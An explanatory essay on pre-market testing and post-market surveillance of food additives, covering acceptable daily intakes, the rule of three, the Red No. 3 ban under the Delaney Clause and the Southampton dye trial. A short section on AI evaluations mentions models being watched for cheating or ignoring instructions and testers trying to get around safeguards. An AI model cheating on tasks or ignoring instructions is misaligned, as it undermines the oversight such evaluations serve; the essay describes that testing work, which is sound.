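# What the regulation of food additives and chemicals teaches about testing AI before release and monitoring it afterwards

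## How products are checked before sale and watched afterwards

Food additives, industrial chemicals, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems are subject to some mix of pre-market testing and post-market surveillance. Pre-market testing means tests that a company must complete, or whose results must satisfy a regulator, before it may sell or release a product. Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence of harm once people are using the product, and acting on it. Testing before sale can keep a harmful product from reaching anyone, but it covers few subjects over a short time. Surveillance can draw on millions of users over decades, but it detects harm only after some of them have suffered it. Regulators of food and chemicals have about a century of experience with both, and governments are now working out how to apply them to AI.

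European Union law requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to evaluate a food additive before companies may use it, and then to keep it under observation and evaluate it again, as Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Re‐evaluation of acesulfame K (E 950) as food additive*. EFSA's *Guidance on the scientific data requirements for an application for authorisation* (2026) lists the studies that a company must submit. The re-evaluations are slow. EFSA has to review every additive that the EU permitted before January 20, 2009, and it finished reviewing acesulfame K, a common sweetener, only in April 2025.

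The burden of proof determines whether the maker must show that a product is safe or the regulator must show that it is not. It matters most when there is no evidence either way, because an untested substance stays off the market if the maker carries the burden and stays on it if the regulator does.

The precautionary principle is a related idea that people often confuse with this one. Its usual wording comes from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It tells them not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when the damage could be serious or impossible to undo. The principle therefore covers only grave threats, and the protection has to do enough good to justify both its expense and what people lose while a useful product is delayed. The wording doesn't specify who should pay for the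 missing studies.

Regulators also separate hazard, the ability to cause harm, from risk, the chance of harm at the exposure that people actually have. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk* gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard in the sea and a risk to someone swimming with it. BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, gives the example of linseed and bitter apricot kernels. Both release hydrogen cyanide when people chew them, but so little that anyone who follows the consumption instructions should come to no harm.

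Assessments of hazard and risk can appear to contradict each other. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports both for the sweetener aspartame. IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), assessed the hazard and classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans, citing "limited evidence". JECFA, the expert committee on food additives that the WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), assessed the risk and reaffirmed that people could eat up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day.

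### From an animal study to a safe dose

JECFA's 40 milligrams is an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount of a substance per kilogram of body weight that experts judge safe to eat every day for life. The method behind it dates from the 1950s, and JECFA still uses ADIs. Food Safety Magazine reported that the committee, at its June 2026 meeting, set a temporary ADI for monk fruit extract and confirmed the existing one for steviol glycosides, the sweeteners in stevia.

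FAO and WHO's *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food* (2009) sets out the full procedure, which starts with animals. Toxicologists feed groups of animals different doses of the chemical, with one group getting none. They then compare the groups' body weight, blood, organs, tumors and so on. The highest dose at which they detect no harmful change is the "no-observed-adverse-effect level", or NOAEL. When there are several studies, JECFA generally takes the lowest relevant NOAEL in the most sensitive species and divides it by a safety factor, usually 100.

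JECFA gave its reasons for wanting a margin in 1958. People may be more susceptible than the test species, they vastly outnumber the animals in a study, and they have illnesses that laboratory animals lack. Nobody knows exactly how much of an additive people eat, and additives may strengthen one another's effects. Toxicologists now usually treat the factor of 100 as 10 times 10, with one 10 for the difference between test animals and the average person and the other for the difference between the average person and a highly sensitive one. FAO and WHO concede that the early choice of numbers was somewhat arbitrary, but later reviews of how much people differ in breaking down and reacting to foreign compounds found 10 a reasonable default. Assessors can raise the factor when, say, nobody has done a long-term study, and lower it when they have good human data.

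Allura Red, the dye that Americans know as Red No. 40, shows the arithmetic. In a 1977 study, researchers fed it to rats at 0, 185, 695 and 2,595 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, beginning with the parents and continuing for up to 121 weeks. Females on the highest dose ended up 12.5% lighter than females that got no dye. At 695 milligrams the researchers found no harm that they could attribute to it. So:

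- 695 ÷ 100 = 6.95, which JECFA rounded to an ADI of 7 milligrams per kilogram
- 7 × 20 = 140 milligrams a day for a child who weighs 20 kilograms

Aguilar, Charrondiere and colleagues (2009) reviewed the dye for EFSA in *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of Allura Red AC (E 129)* and kept the acceptable daily intake (ADI) at 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 140 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child. At the time, the EU allowed up to 500 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of food, so 280 grams of food at that limit would use up the child's daily allowance. The panel's estimates suggest that most children stayed under the ADI. Assuming the highest levels of use that industry and food agencies reported, average intake among European children aged 1 to 10 was 0.5 to 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For heavy consumers, at the 95th percentile, the upper estimate was 8.5,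 or 170 milligrams for the 20-kilogram child. That is over the ADI, but about an eightieth of the dose that caused no observed harm in rats.

The choice of test animal can change the ADI considerably. In two-year studies of acesulfame K, neither dogs nor rats showed harm even at the highest doses, 900 milligrams per kilogram for dogs and 1,500 for rats. Dividing those doses by 100 gives an ADI of 9 or 15 milligrams per kilogram, which allows the same child 180 or 300 milligrams a day. JECFA switched from the dog figure to the rat figure in 1991, partly because two years is a larger share of a rat's life. The EU's scientific committee kept the dog figure because the sweetener reaches levels several times higher in dogs' blood than in rats'. The EU figure rose to 15 only when Castle and colleagues revisited the question in 2025. Because the studies found no harmful dose, neither ADI shows where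 harm begins.

Another weakness of the NOAEL is that it depends on how well the study could detect harm. According to FAO and WHO, the true effect at the NOAEL in a typical animal study may be anywhere from zero to 10% or more. Small studies miss more harm, so they tend to yield higher NOAELs and looser limits, which gives companies little incentive to run large ones. Toxicologists can instead fit a curve through all the results and start from the benchmark dose, which is the dose that produces a small, fixed response, such as 5%. They use the low end of the estimated range for that dose, so that poor data lower the limit instead of raising it.

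### What a clean test leaves open

How much harm can a test miss when nothing goes wrong in it? Suppose that *n* subjects take a product and none of them has a particular bad reaction. Let *p* be the true chance of that reaction. One subject escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* escape it, if their chances are independent, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the true risk, the less likely a clean result. The usual convention is to look for the highest risk that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

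(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of *n* subjects has the reaction, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in *n*.

This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use it, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, those records were compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% or up to 12%.

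For 50 rats, about the size of a group in many long-term studies, the rule gives a ceiling of 3/50, or 6%. For 1,000 human volunteers it gives 0.3%, a figure Aronson also uses in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*. If the product has 100 million users, 0.3% is 300,000 people. To lower the ceiling to 1,000 cases, the company would need 300,000 volunteers, all unharmed.

These figures are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper from the University of Strathclyde, warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. In another respect the rule is too optimistic, because it assumes that any case would stand out. If undosed rats sometimes develop the same tumor, researchers need more animals to tell a real increase from chance.

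Toxicologists make up for small groups of test animals mainly by raising the dose. If a chemical harmed one rat in 1,000 at the dose people get, a group of 50 would have about a 5% chance of containing a case. At a dose that harmed one rat in five, the same group would almost certainly contain several. This is why the top dose in the Allura Red study was some 370 times the eventual ADI, given in feed that was more than 5% dye.

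Testing animals at high doses makes the results less relevant to people. A large dose can overwhelm the pathways by which a body breaks a chemical down, causing damage that a small dose never would. It can also disturb the gut bacteria or deprive the animal of nutrients. Researchers must then use the high-dose results to estimate the risk at human doses. FAO and WHO point out that several equations may fit the animal data but give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude at low doses. For cancer, US law avoided this problem with the Delaney Clause, which bars food additives that cause cancer in animals, whatever the dose.

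Rarity is only one reason why tests miss harms, and higher doses do little about the others. Another is delay, since some cancers appear decades after the exposure that caused them. Rat studies help because two years is most of a rat's life, but human trials are short. In one of the longer trials, cited by FAO and WHO, 53 people took large amounts of aspartame for 26 weeks. Such a trial can show whether people tolerate a sweetener, but not what happens after 20 years.

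Test subjects also tend to be healthier and more alike than the public. In 1978, researchers gave Allura Red to 52 patients with a history of hives or swelling, and about 15% reacted to doses of just 1 or 10 milligrams. Later, better controlled studies suggest such sensitivity is uncommon, but Aguilar and colleagues accepted that sensitive people may react to amounts within the acceptable daily intake (ADI). Food allergy trials have a similar gap because doctors leave out some of the patients at risk of the most dangerous reactions.

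Laboratories mostly test one substance at a time, but people eat many together. If a laboratory tests a mixture and finds that it does harm, nobody can tell which ingredient to restrict.

Harms are hardest to catch when nobody thought to measure them. JECFA based its 1980 ADI for Allura Red on the growth and weight of rats. Three years later, another team published a study that also tracked behavior. Rats given the dye ran less on their exercise wheels, even at the lowest dose tested, 1,250 milligrams per kilogram. Weighing the rats more carefully would not have revealed this. EFSA's panel saw no clear relation between dose and effect in that study and left the ADI unchanged, which seems fair given how high the doses were.

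### Watching products in use

Surveillance can in principle pick up all of these, since it covers the real population at real doses for as long as the product is on sale. It begins with a safety signal, which is any early information suggesting that a product may be causing harm, such as a cluster of complaints or an odd pattern in hospital records. Researchers then compare people with different levels of exposure. They can start from patients with a disease and ask what they ate (a case–control study), which is fairly quick but relies on memory. They can also follow large groups over time and see who falls ill (a cohort study), which gives stronger evidence but costs more and may take many years.

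Monitoring foods after they go on sale has had modest results. When the meat substitute Quorn was introduced, its makers sold it in only part of the United Kingdom so that researchers could compare health between regions. This was an early form of staged release, in which a small group gets a product first and access widens as evidence comes in. However, FAO and WHO describe such comparisons as "very insensitive" and able to give only limited reassurance after the event. The US Food and Drug Administration has also collected complaints about aspartame and the fat substitute olestra, but these are hard to interpret because their number and kind depend heavily on media coverage. For medicines, by contrast, reports about single patients have revealed side effects that toxicology tests missed.

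Some harms are easier to notice after sale than others. If a product causes an otherwise rare disease, a few alert doctors may be enough to spot it. If it slightly raises the number of heart attacks, each victim looks like any other heart patient, and the harm can stay hidden among millions of users unless someone looks for it.

### Testing AI systems before release

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for example, to write software, draft letters, or talk through an illness. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Some resemble exams, with questions on biology or chemistry relevant to building a weapon. In others, the model tries to break into a simulated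 computer network, or works alone on a long programming job while testers watch whether it cheats or ignores instructions. Testers also pose as malicious users and try to get around its safeguards. Developers run most of these tests themselves, sometimes with government bodies or outside specialists. The rule of three applies to 1,000 test conversations with no failures as it does to 1,000 healthy volunteers, but only if the conversations are a fair sample of what users will later ask. Nobody knows how to draw that sample for a system with unplanned uses.

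## Red No. 3, banned from food 35 years after it was banned from cosmetics

In the fall of 1950, children across the United States fell ill after eating orange Halloween candy. *Halloween horror led to stricter food safety law* (2022), by the campaign group Environmental Working Group (EWG), describes dozens of cases of severe diarrhea and stomach cramps. The cause was Orange No. 1, a dye the government had approved for food in 1907. *Color Additives History* (2003), by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts the dye at 1% to 2% of the candy, while a 2025 EWG article puts it at up to 1,500 parts per million, or 0.15%.

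Also in 1950, Representative James Delaney began hearings on whether pesticide residues and food additives might cause cancer. The hearings and the poisonings prompted the FDA to re-examine all the colors it had approved, and over the next few years it withdrew several that caused serious adverse effects.

Congress dealt with both worries in the Color Additive Amendments, *Public Law 86-618* (1960). Companies could now use a color only if the FDA had listed it as safe for that use, and whoever wanted the listing had to prove the color was safe. Colors did not get the exemption that lets companies use other food ingredients without approval if those ingredients are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

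### What a color additive petition must show

A company that wants to sell a new color, or put an old one to a new use, sends the FDA a petition. The company has to identify the chemical, explain how the color is made, and set limits on impurities. It must also show that the color is stable and supply a method for measuring it in finished products. The company describes the intended uses, proposes any limits on them, estimates how much people will consume, and submits its safety studies.

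The FDA announces the petition and reviews the data and any public comments. The standard is "a reasonable certainty of no harm". In applying it, the FDA must consider people's probable intake, the combined effect of related substances in the diet, and the safety factors that experts apply to animal data, usually a factor of 100. If the evidence satisfies the agency, it issues a regulation that lists the color and states where companies may use it.

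Manufacturers of synthetic dyes must also send the FDA a sample of every batch, which chemists test for lead, arsenic, mercury and other impurities, typically in under five working days. The tests catch contaminated batches, but they can't reveal that the dye itself is harmful.

### Provisional listing

About 200 colors were already in use in 1960. Congress gave them a provisional listing, which let companies keep selling them until the necessary studies were complete. This was a temporary form of grandfathering, which means letting existing products stay on the market without passing the tests required of new ones.

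Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye also known as erythrosine, was one of the 200. The government had approved it in 1907, together with Orange No. 1. In 1968 the dye manufacturers' trade association petitioned for a permanent listing for its use in food and in drugs that people swallow, and the FDA granted it the next year. The cosmetics industry petitioned in September 1969 but had not finished the studies of external use, so the dye's use in cosmetics and drugs for the skin stayed on the provisional list.

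In 1976 the FDA reviewed the old safety studies of its provisionally listed colors and found many of them inadequate. Most had used 25 animals per group, but the FDA now recommended at least 50. In some, too few animals had lived to a meaningful age, or the researchers had examined too few tissues. In others, the researchers had seen tumors but had not examined them under a microscope. The FDA ordered new long-term studies of 31 colors, including Red No. 3, and set the dye's provisional listing to expire in January 1981.

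By October 1989 the FDA had postponed the closing date for Red No. 3 more than 20 times, often by only two months. Opponents challenged the extensions in court three times and lost each time. In 1982 an appeals court noted that the law set no limit on how many extensions the FDA could grant or how long a provisional listing could last. The extensions only had to be consistent with public health, and the studies had to be going forward in good faith.

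One critic complained that all this "makes a mockery" of permanent listing. The FDA answered in *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985) that it could keep extending a listing as long as the available tests did not show a hazard to the public. The law had required manufacturers to prove their dyes safe since 1960, but a dye could stay on sale while its safety was unresolved, as if the FDA had to prove it unsafe.

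Other dyes besides Red No. 3 have also spent a long time with only provisional approval. Time's *Death of a Dye* reported that Red No. 2 had held provisional approval for more than 15 years before the FDA withdrew that approval, after a test found more cancer in aged female rats given large doses. "Lakes", which are dyes bound to a solid such as an aluminum compound, still have only a provisional listing, according to the copy of the current federal rules kept by Lexaris, an online collection of laws.

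### Thyroid tumors in male rats

The dye manufacturers paid a Michigan laboratory to do the new studies of Red No. 3. The FDA reviewed the results in *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3* (1990). The laboratory fed the dye to rats before and during mating, and then to their offspring for up to 28 months. In one study the dye made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the food, and two groups got none. The FDA decided that rats could tolerate more, so the laboratory ran another study with one group on 4% and one on none. It also fed mice up to 3% for two years, with 60 males and 60 females in each group, and found no harm.

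The clearest harm was in the thyroid glands of male rats on the 4% diet. The FDA and the manufacturers each reported their own counts:

| Male rats with thyroid tumors | FDA: no dye | FDA: 4% dye | Manufacturers: no dye | Manufacturers: 4% dye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 of 68 | 14 of 68 | 1 of 69 | 15 of 69 |
| Malignant | 1 of 68 | 5 of 68 | 2 of 69 | 3 of 69 |
| Either | 2 of 68 | 18 of 68 | – | – |

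The counts are close, but the two sides disagreed about whether they showed that the dye caused cancer. The manufacturers analyzed benign and malignant tumors separately, and 3 malignant cases against 2 is no evidence of an effect. The FDA combined them because it regarded the benign tumors as an earlier stage of the malignant ones. The combined total is 18, not 19, presumably because one rat had both kinds. The resulting rates were 26.5% against 2.9%, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand such studies. In 1983 a panel of the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, sided with the FDA and called the results "convincing evidence" that the dye caused cancer in male rats.

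The rest of the data was less consistent. The FDA also found more tumors than expected in males at all three lower doses, but no strong evidence that the rate rose with the dose. Females had more benign tumors at 1% dye but not at 4%.

Earlier long-term studies had found no sign of cancer, and the FDA had approved the dye for food based on tests from that era. Small groups alone probably don't explain why the earlier studies missed the tumors, because a 26.5% tumor rate in a group of 25 rats would have meant six or seven animals with tumors. The poor examination of tissues may have mattered more.

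In the first study, a diet with 0.5% dye gave male rats about 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so a 4% diet would provide roughly 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. That is about 8,000 times the highest human intake, which the FDA later put at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram.

### The hormone hypothesis

The manufacturers put most of their effort into explaining how the tumors arose. They first suggested excess iodine, which the dye contains, but their own follow-up study didn't support this. They then proposed a chain of events involving hormones:

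1. The thyroid makes a hormone called T4, which the liver and kidneys turn into a more active one, T3. Large amounts of the dye block this conversion, so T3 falls.
2. The pituitary gland reacts by releasing more thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH).
3. TSH drives the thyroid to work harder. After many months of this, its cells enlarge and multiply, and some form tumors.

If the dye causes the tumors by disturbing hormones, there should be a safe dose, since an amount too small to disturb the hormones would not cause the tumors. If it damages DNA directly, regulators can't assume that a safe dose exists.

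In 1990 the FDA found the idea plausible but unproven. Nobody had measured hormone levels in the 28-month studies. The follow-up studies lasted seven months at most, and in the longest one the overall difference in TSH between dosed and undosed rats was not statistically significant. Some tests on mammalian cells also suggested that the dye could damage genes or chromosomes, though tests on bacteria did not.

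A government review panel had been less concerned in 1987. It thought an indirect mechanism was more likely, and added that if the dye did cause tumors in people who ate it, there would be too few cases for any human study to detect.

Rough arithmetic supports the panel on that last point. The cosmetics industry estimated that Red No. 3 in lip products added a cancer risk of at most 1 in 1.2 million. If 250 million Americans had all run that risk over a 70-year lifetime, there would have been about 200 additional cases, or three a year. The FDA did not accept all the assumptions behind the estimate, but even a risk ten times as high would have meant only 30 additional cases a year. Post-market surveillance was unlikely to detect so small an increase, so animal tests were the main source of evidence.

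### The Delaney Clause

Under the ordinary safety standard, the FDA could have considered whether a risk of 1 in 1.2 million was small enough to accept. The Delaney Clause doesn't allow this. The version in the 1960 amendments deems a color unsafe if the government finds that it can "induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose, the mechanism or the size of the risk to people.

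In 1985 the FDA argued that it could overlook trivial risks under the Delaney Clause. It cited an earlier ruling that courts may presume such an exception "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid", and maintained that Congress had not been. Two years later, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, the appeals court decided that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid, and allowed no exception. The FDA (1988) then had to withdraw D&C Red No. 19, a color for cosmetics and external drugs, which it had hoped to keep because the risk was trivial.

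Next, in early 1990, the FDA rejected the cosmetics industry's petition for Red No. 3 and let the provisional listing lapse, which ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in drugs for the skin. The dye stayed legal in food because its food listing was permanent, so it remained in force until the FDA repealed it, whereas a provisional listing ended unless the FDA renewed it. The FDA did not repeal the food listing. The outcome made little sense as health policy, because companies could still put the dye in candy but not in face makeup, even though less than 1% of it passes through skin.

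### The petition and the ban

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, petitioned the FDA about the dye in 2008. It filed a formal color additive petition in 2022, with 20 other organizations and three individuals. California banned the dye from food in 2023. The FDA granted the petition in January 2025 (*Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest*, 2025). Food companies have until January 15, 2027, to stop using the dye, and makers of drugs taken by mouth have until January 18, 2028. Both may still sell what they produced before those dates. The food deadline falls more than 44 years after the FDA received the results of the 4% study.

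The order is unusual because the FDA concludes in it that Red No. 3 meets the safety standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, and then revokes the listing "as a matter of law". The dye did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA now accepts that it doesn't damage DNA. Rodents are much more sensitive than people to this kind of hormonal disturbance, and studies in people have not found that the dye consistently changes thyroid hormones.

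The FDA also compares the highest human intake, 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, with the 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day that had no effect on thyroid hormones in male rats. It calls this a 210-fold margin, although 35.8 divided by 0.25 is about 143. Both margins are above the usual factor of 100.

When the FDA (2025) announced the ban, it said that the available science does not support claims that the dye in food puts people at risk. The International Association of Color Manufacturers quickly agreed, in a response titled "FDA Confirms Color Additive Remains Safe for Human Consumption" (IACM, 2025).

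The petitioners' main argument was legal and did not depend on any harm to people. The FDA had found in 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats, and the law forbids such dyes. CSPI accuses the agency of neglecting a legal duty for more than 34 years. That accusation is hard to answer, and the FDA's order doesn't answer it. CSPI also calls the dye harmful and the ban a win for public health, but the evidence for those claims is much thinner.

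Still, the FDA's reassurance goes a little further than its evidence. The agency says in its announcement that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats "does not occur in humans", but concedes in its order that the exact mechanism in rats "has not been determined". The human studies are the better reason for confidence.

### A harm left too long, or a harmless dye?

In 1990 the FDA believed that Red No. 3 caused cancer in animals and might damage genes, and it had rejected the industry's case for a safe dose. Given that evidence, leaving the dye in candy and cakes that many children eat was risky. Later research suggests that doing so caused little or no harm, but the FDA could not have known this at the time. By 2025 the evidence had shifted, and the ban will probably prevent very few cancers, if any.

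Critics of the Delaney Clause have a fair complaint. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) that most other regulators weigh the actual risk, and that companies may replace a banned dye with one that scientists have studied less. The clause applies only once a test has found that an additive causes cancer, so the FDA can't use it against a dye that nobody has tested well.

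A rigid rule still has an advantage, because a regulator that must settle the mechanism before it acts can be delayed almost indefinitely. The manufacturers and the FDA spent most of the 1980s arguing about rat hormones, and the Delaney Clause makes that argument irrelevant. The clause's weakness in this case was that it dictated what the FDA had to do but set no deadline.

### The FDA's new program for chemicals already in food

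It took outside petitioners to get Red No. 3 out of food. In May 2026 the FDA completed a program meant to find such cases itself, by reassessing chemicals that are already on the market. The FDA describes the process as follows:

1. Staff look for safety signals in scientific studies, news reports, complaints of illness and the findings of foreign regulators, partly with the help of AI.
2. In triage, they decide whether a signal calls for urgent action, a full assessment, or more monitoring.
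3. They rank the chemicals that need a full assessment, putting those with the greatest potential effect on public health first.
4. Scientists assess the chemical. The FDA asks for data and allows 60 days for replies, publishes a preliminary assessment, takes comments for another 60 days, and then issues a final version.
5. The FDA decides what to do. It can revoke or narrow an approval, set limits, arrange a recall, agree a voluntary phase-out with industry, or leave things as they are.

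The ranking should help the FDA avoid spending years on a minor risk while a larger one waits, but the Delaney Clause still overrides it. If there are signs that an approved additive causes cancer, the FDA promises a faster assessment, and it will revoke the approval if the evidence holds up. The FDA could therefore assess another additive like Red No. 3 before a chemical that does people more harm in some other way.

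BHA and BHT, which keep fats and oils from spoiling, and azodicarbonamide, which whitens flour and conditions dough, are among the first chemicals to go through the process. The FDA is also pressing companies to give up six other synthetic dyes voluntarily. In July 2026, *Revocation of the Color Additive Listing for Use of Orange B* (2026) delisted a dye that companies could use only on the casings or surfaces of frankfurters and sausages.

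The program has no overall time limit. The FDA says the length of a review will depend on the complexity of the chemical, the agency's staff and money, and what else is urgent. It gives August 19, 2025, as the starting date for its reviews of BHA, BHT and azodicarbonamide. Almost nine months later, on May 12, 2026, BHA had reached the scientific assessment, while the FDA was still gathering information on the other two and deciding whether to assess them.

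## Synthetic food dyes and children's behaviour

In the 1970s the American pediatrician Benjamin Feingold claimed that artificial colors and some other additives made children hyperactive. This safety signal was hard to check. Many children are restless for other reasons, so complaints from parents prove little, and the animal studies used to approve the dyes were not designed to measure behavior. Small trials on children gave mixed results.

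### The Southampton trial

The UK Food Standards Agency funded the largest trial on children from the general population, which took place in Southampton, England. In *Food additives and hyperactive behaviour*, McCann, Barrett and colleagues (2007) tested two mixtures of dyes and the preservative sodium benzoate on 153 three-year-olds and 144 children aged eight or nine.

For six weeks the families kept these additives out of the children's food, and each child drank fruit juice supplied by the researchers every day. In one week the juice contained mix A, in another mix B, and in a third neither (the placebo). The order was random, with a week of placebo between test weeks so that any effect could wear off. Every child got all three drinks (a crossover design), so the researchers could compare the same child's behaviour on each. The trial was double-blind, meaning neither the families nor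 the researchers knew which drink a child was getting. As a check on the blinding, 40 young adults tasted the drinks, and more of them suspected additives in the placebo than in either mix.

| Milligrams a day | Mix A, age 3 | Mix B, age 3 | Mix A, age 8–9 | Mix B, age 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset yellow (Yellow No. 6) | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 |
| Carmoisine | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.12 | 15.6 |
| Tartrazine (Yellow No. 5) | 7.5 | – | 9.36 | – |
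| Ponceau 4R | 5 | – | 6.25 | – |
| Quinoline yellow | – | 7.5 | – | 15.6 |
| Allura Red (Red No. 40) | – | 7.5 | – | 15.6 |
| Sodium benzoate | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The doses of dye were ordinary. The three-year-olds got about as much dye as in two small bags of candy, and the older children got two bags' worth in mix A and four in mix B. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms, the Allura Red in mix B comes to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a fourteenth of the acceptable daily intake (ADI).

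Each week parents and teachers rated the children's behavior, and trained observers watched each child at school for 24 minutes. The older children also took a computer test of attention. The researchers combined the results into one hyperactivity score and measured differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much children's scores normally vary. The table shows how much higher the scores were than on placebo, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

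| | All children | Children who drank at least 85% of the juice and had complete scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age 3, mix A | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.60) |
| Age 3, mix B | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.48) |
| Age 8–9, mix A | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) |
| Age 8–9, mix B | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.22) | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.28) |

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average child from the 50th percentile for hyperactivity to about the 58th. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) score about two standard deviations above other children, so the effect is roughly a tenth of that gap.

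In the full samples, the two mixes had nearly the same estimated effect on three-year-olds, 0.20 for mix A and 0.17 for mix B, although mix B contained more dye. Only mix A's effect was statistically significant, because its interval just excluded zero while mix B's included it. Among the older children, only mix B had a significant effect, which makes the results look inconsistent. It is more troubling that the two age groups' scores depended mainly on different measures. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *EFSA colour re-evaluation pending Southampton verdict* (2007), a later analysis found that parents' ratings contributed most to the three-year-olds' scores, while the computer test contributed most to the older children's.

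The averages also don't show how the effect was distributed. An average increase of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that every child became slightly more restless, or that one in ten became worse by two standard deviations and the rest did not change. McCann and colleagues saw large differences between children, but each child had only one week on each mix, so a child's worse behaviour that week might have had another cause. Researchers would have to test the same children repeatedly to identify the sensitive ones.

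### Why the trial could not identify one dye

Each mix contained four dyes and a preservative, and the placebo contained none of them, so any one of the five could have caused the effect, or several could have acted together. Comparing the two mixes doesn't help much, because they differed in some of their dyes and in the doses of the dyes they shared.

McCann and colleagues suggested a follow-up with four groups: dyes alone, preservative alone, both, and neither. That would separate the effect of the dyes from that of the preservative, but it would not separate the effects of the individual dyes. Testing every combination of the six dyes and the preservative would require 2⁷, or 128, different drinks.

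Testing one dye at a time is more practical, but the effect may be smaller and so harder to detect. The researchers had calculated that 80 children would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32. The number of children needed rises with the inverse square of the effect:

- for an effect of 0.18, the average in the trial, 80 × (0.32 ÷ 0.18)² ≈ 250 children
- for a dye responsible for half of that, 80 × (0.32 ÷ 0.09)² ≈ 1,000 children

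Regulators need results for single dyes because they set an ADI for each substance separately.

### Europe required a warning

EFSA (2008) concluded that the trial provided "limited evidence" of a small effect on some children's activity and attention, and did not change the ADIs. It cited the use of mixtures, the inconsistent results, the lack of a plausible biological mechanism and the lack of information on how the effect varied with dose. No one knew whether such small changes would interfere with schoolwork either. The Southampton team agreed that the average effect was small but stressed that some children responded more than others.

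Nine months later the EU adopted a warning label anyway. *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires labels on food containing any of the six dyes to name the dye and state that it "may have an adverse effect on activity and attention in children". The rule took effect on July 20, 2010, with exceptions for most alcoholic drinks and for marks stamped on meat and eggshells.

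The label doesn't apply to sodium benzoate, although every active drink in the trial contained it. The evidence gave no reason to treat this preservative differently from the dyes, but the consequences of removing them do give one. McCann and colleagues pointed out that a preservative has an important function, while artificial coloring might seem superfluous.

CSPI (2022) suggests that manufacturers switched to vegetable extracts to avoid the label. The label may not be the only reason they switched, since the UK Food Standards Agency had also asked companies to withdraw the six dyes voluntarily, as Telford & Wrekin Council's *Colours in food* notes.

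### The FDA asked for stronger proof

CSPI's 2008 petition asked the FDA to ban Red No. 3 and seven other dyes, and to require a warning in the meantime. The agency reviewed 33 clinical trials and took the question to an advisory committee in March 2011.

The FDA's *Background Document for the Food Advisory Committee* (2011) concluded that studies had not established that dyes cause hyperactivity in children generally. It accepted that dyes and other foods might worsen the symptoms of some children with ADHD. It attributed this to an unusual intolerance in those children rather than to any inherent toxicity, though the distinction makes little difference to a child who reacts.

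The FDA gave less weight to any effect that only one kind of observer had detected. In 14 of the 33 trials, that observer was a parent. Asking for confirmation from a second kind of observer is sensible, but it can hide a real effect. In a pilot study by McCann and colleagues, behavior changed within about an hour of a dose. If a child has a dyed drink after school and calms down by morning, the teacher won't see the change. Blinding, if it works, should also stop parents' expectations from favoring one drink, and the FDA thought every trial should check whether it had worked.

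The Los Angeles Times' *FDA advisors recommend more study of food dyes* (2011) reports that 11 of the committee's 14 members agreed that a causal link had not been established, and 13 wanted more research. A proposal for more information on labels failed by 8 votes to 6. The FDA did not ask the committee about a ban.

Michael Jacobson of CSPI said that the FDA should have asked whether the dyes had been proved safe. The 1960 law does require this proof, but as with Red No. 3, the dyes stayed on sale during the dispute.

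### California's review and the old intake limits

In 2021 California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) reached a different conclusion from much of the same evidence. In *Potential impacts of synthetic food dyes on activity and attention in children*, its scientists Miller, Steinmaus and colleagues (2022) describe 25 "challenge" studies, in which researchers gave children a known dose of dye. Sixteen found some association with behavior, which was statistically significant in 13. The other three had effects large enough to count, although chance could explain them.

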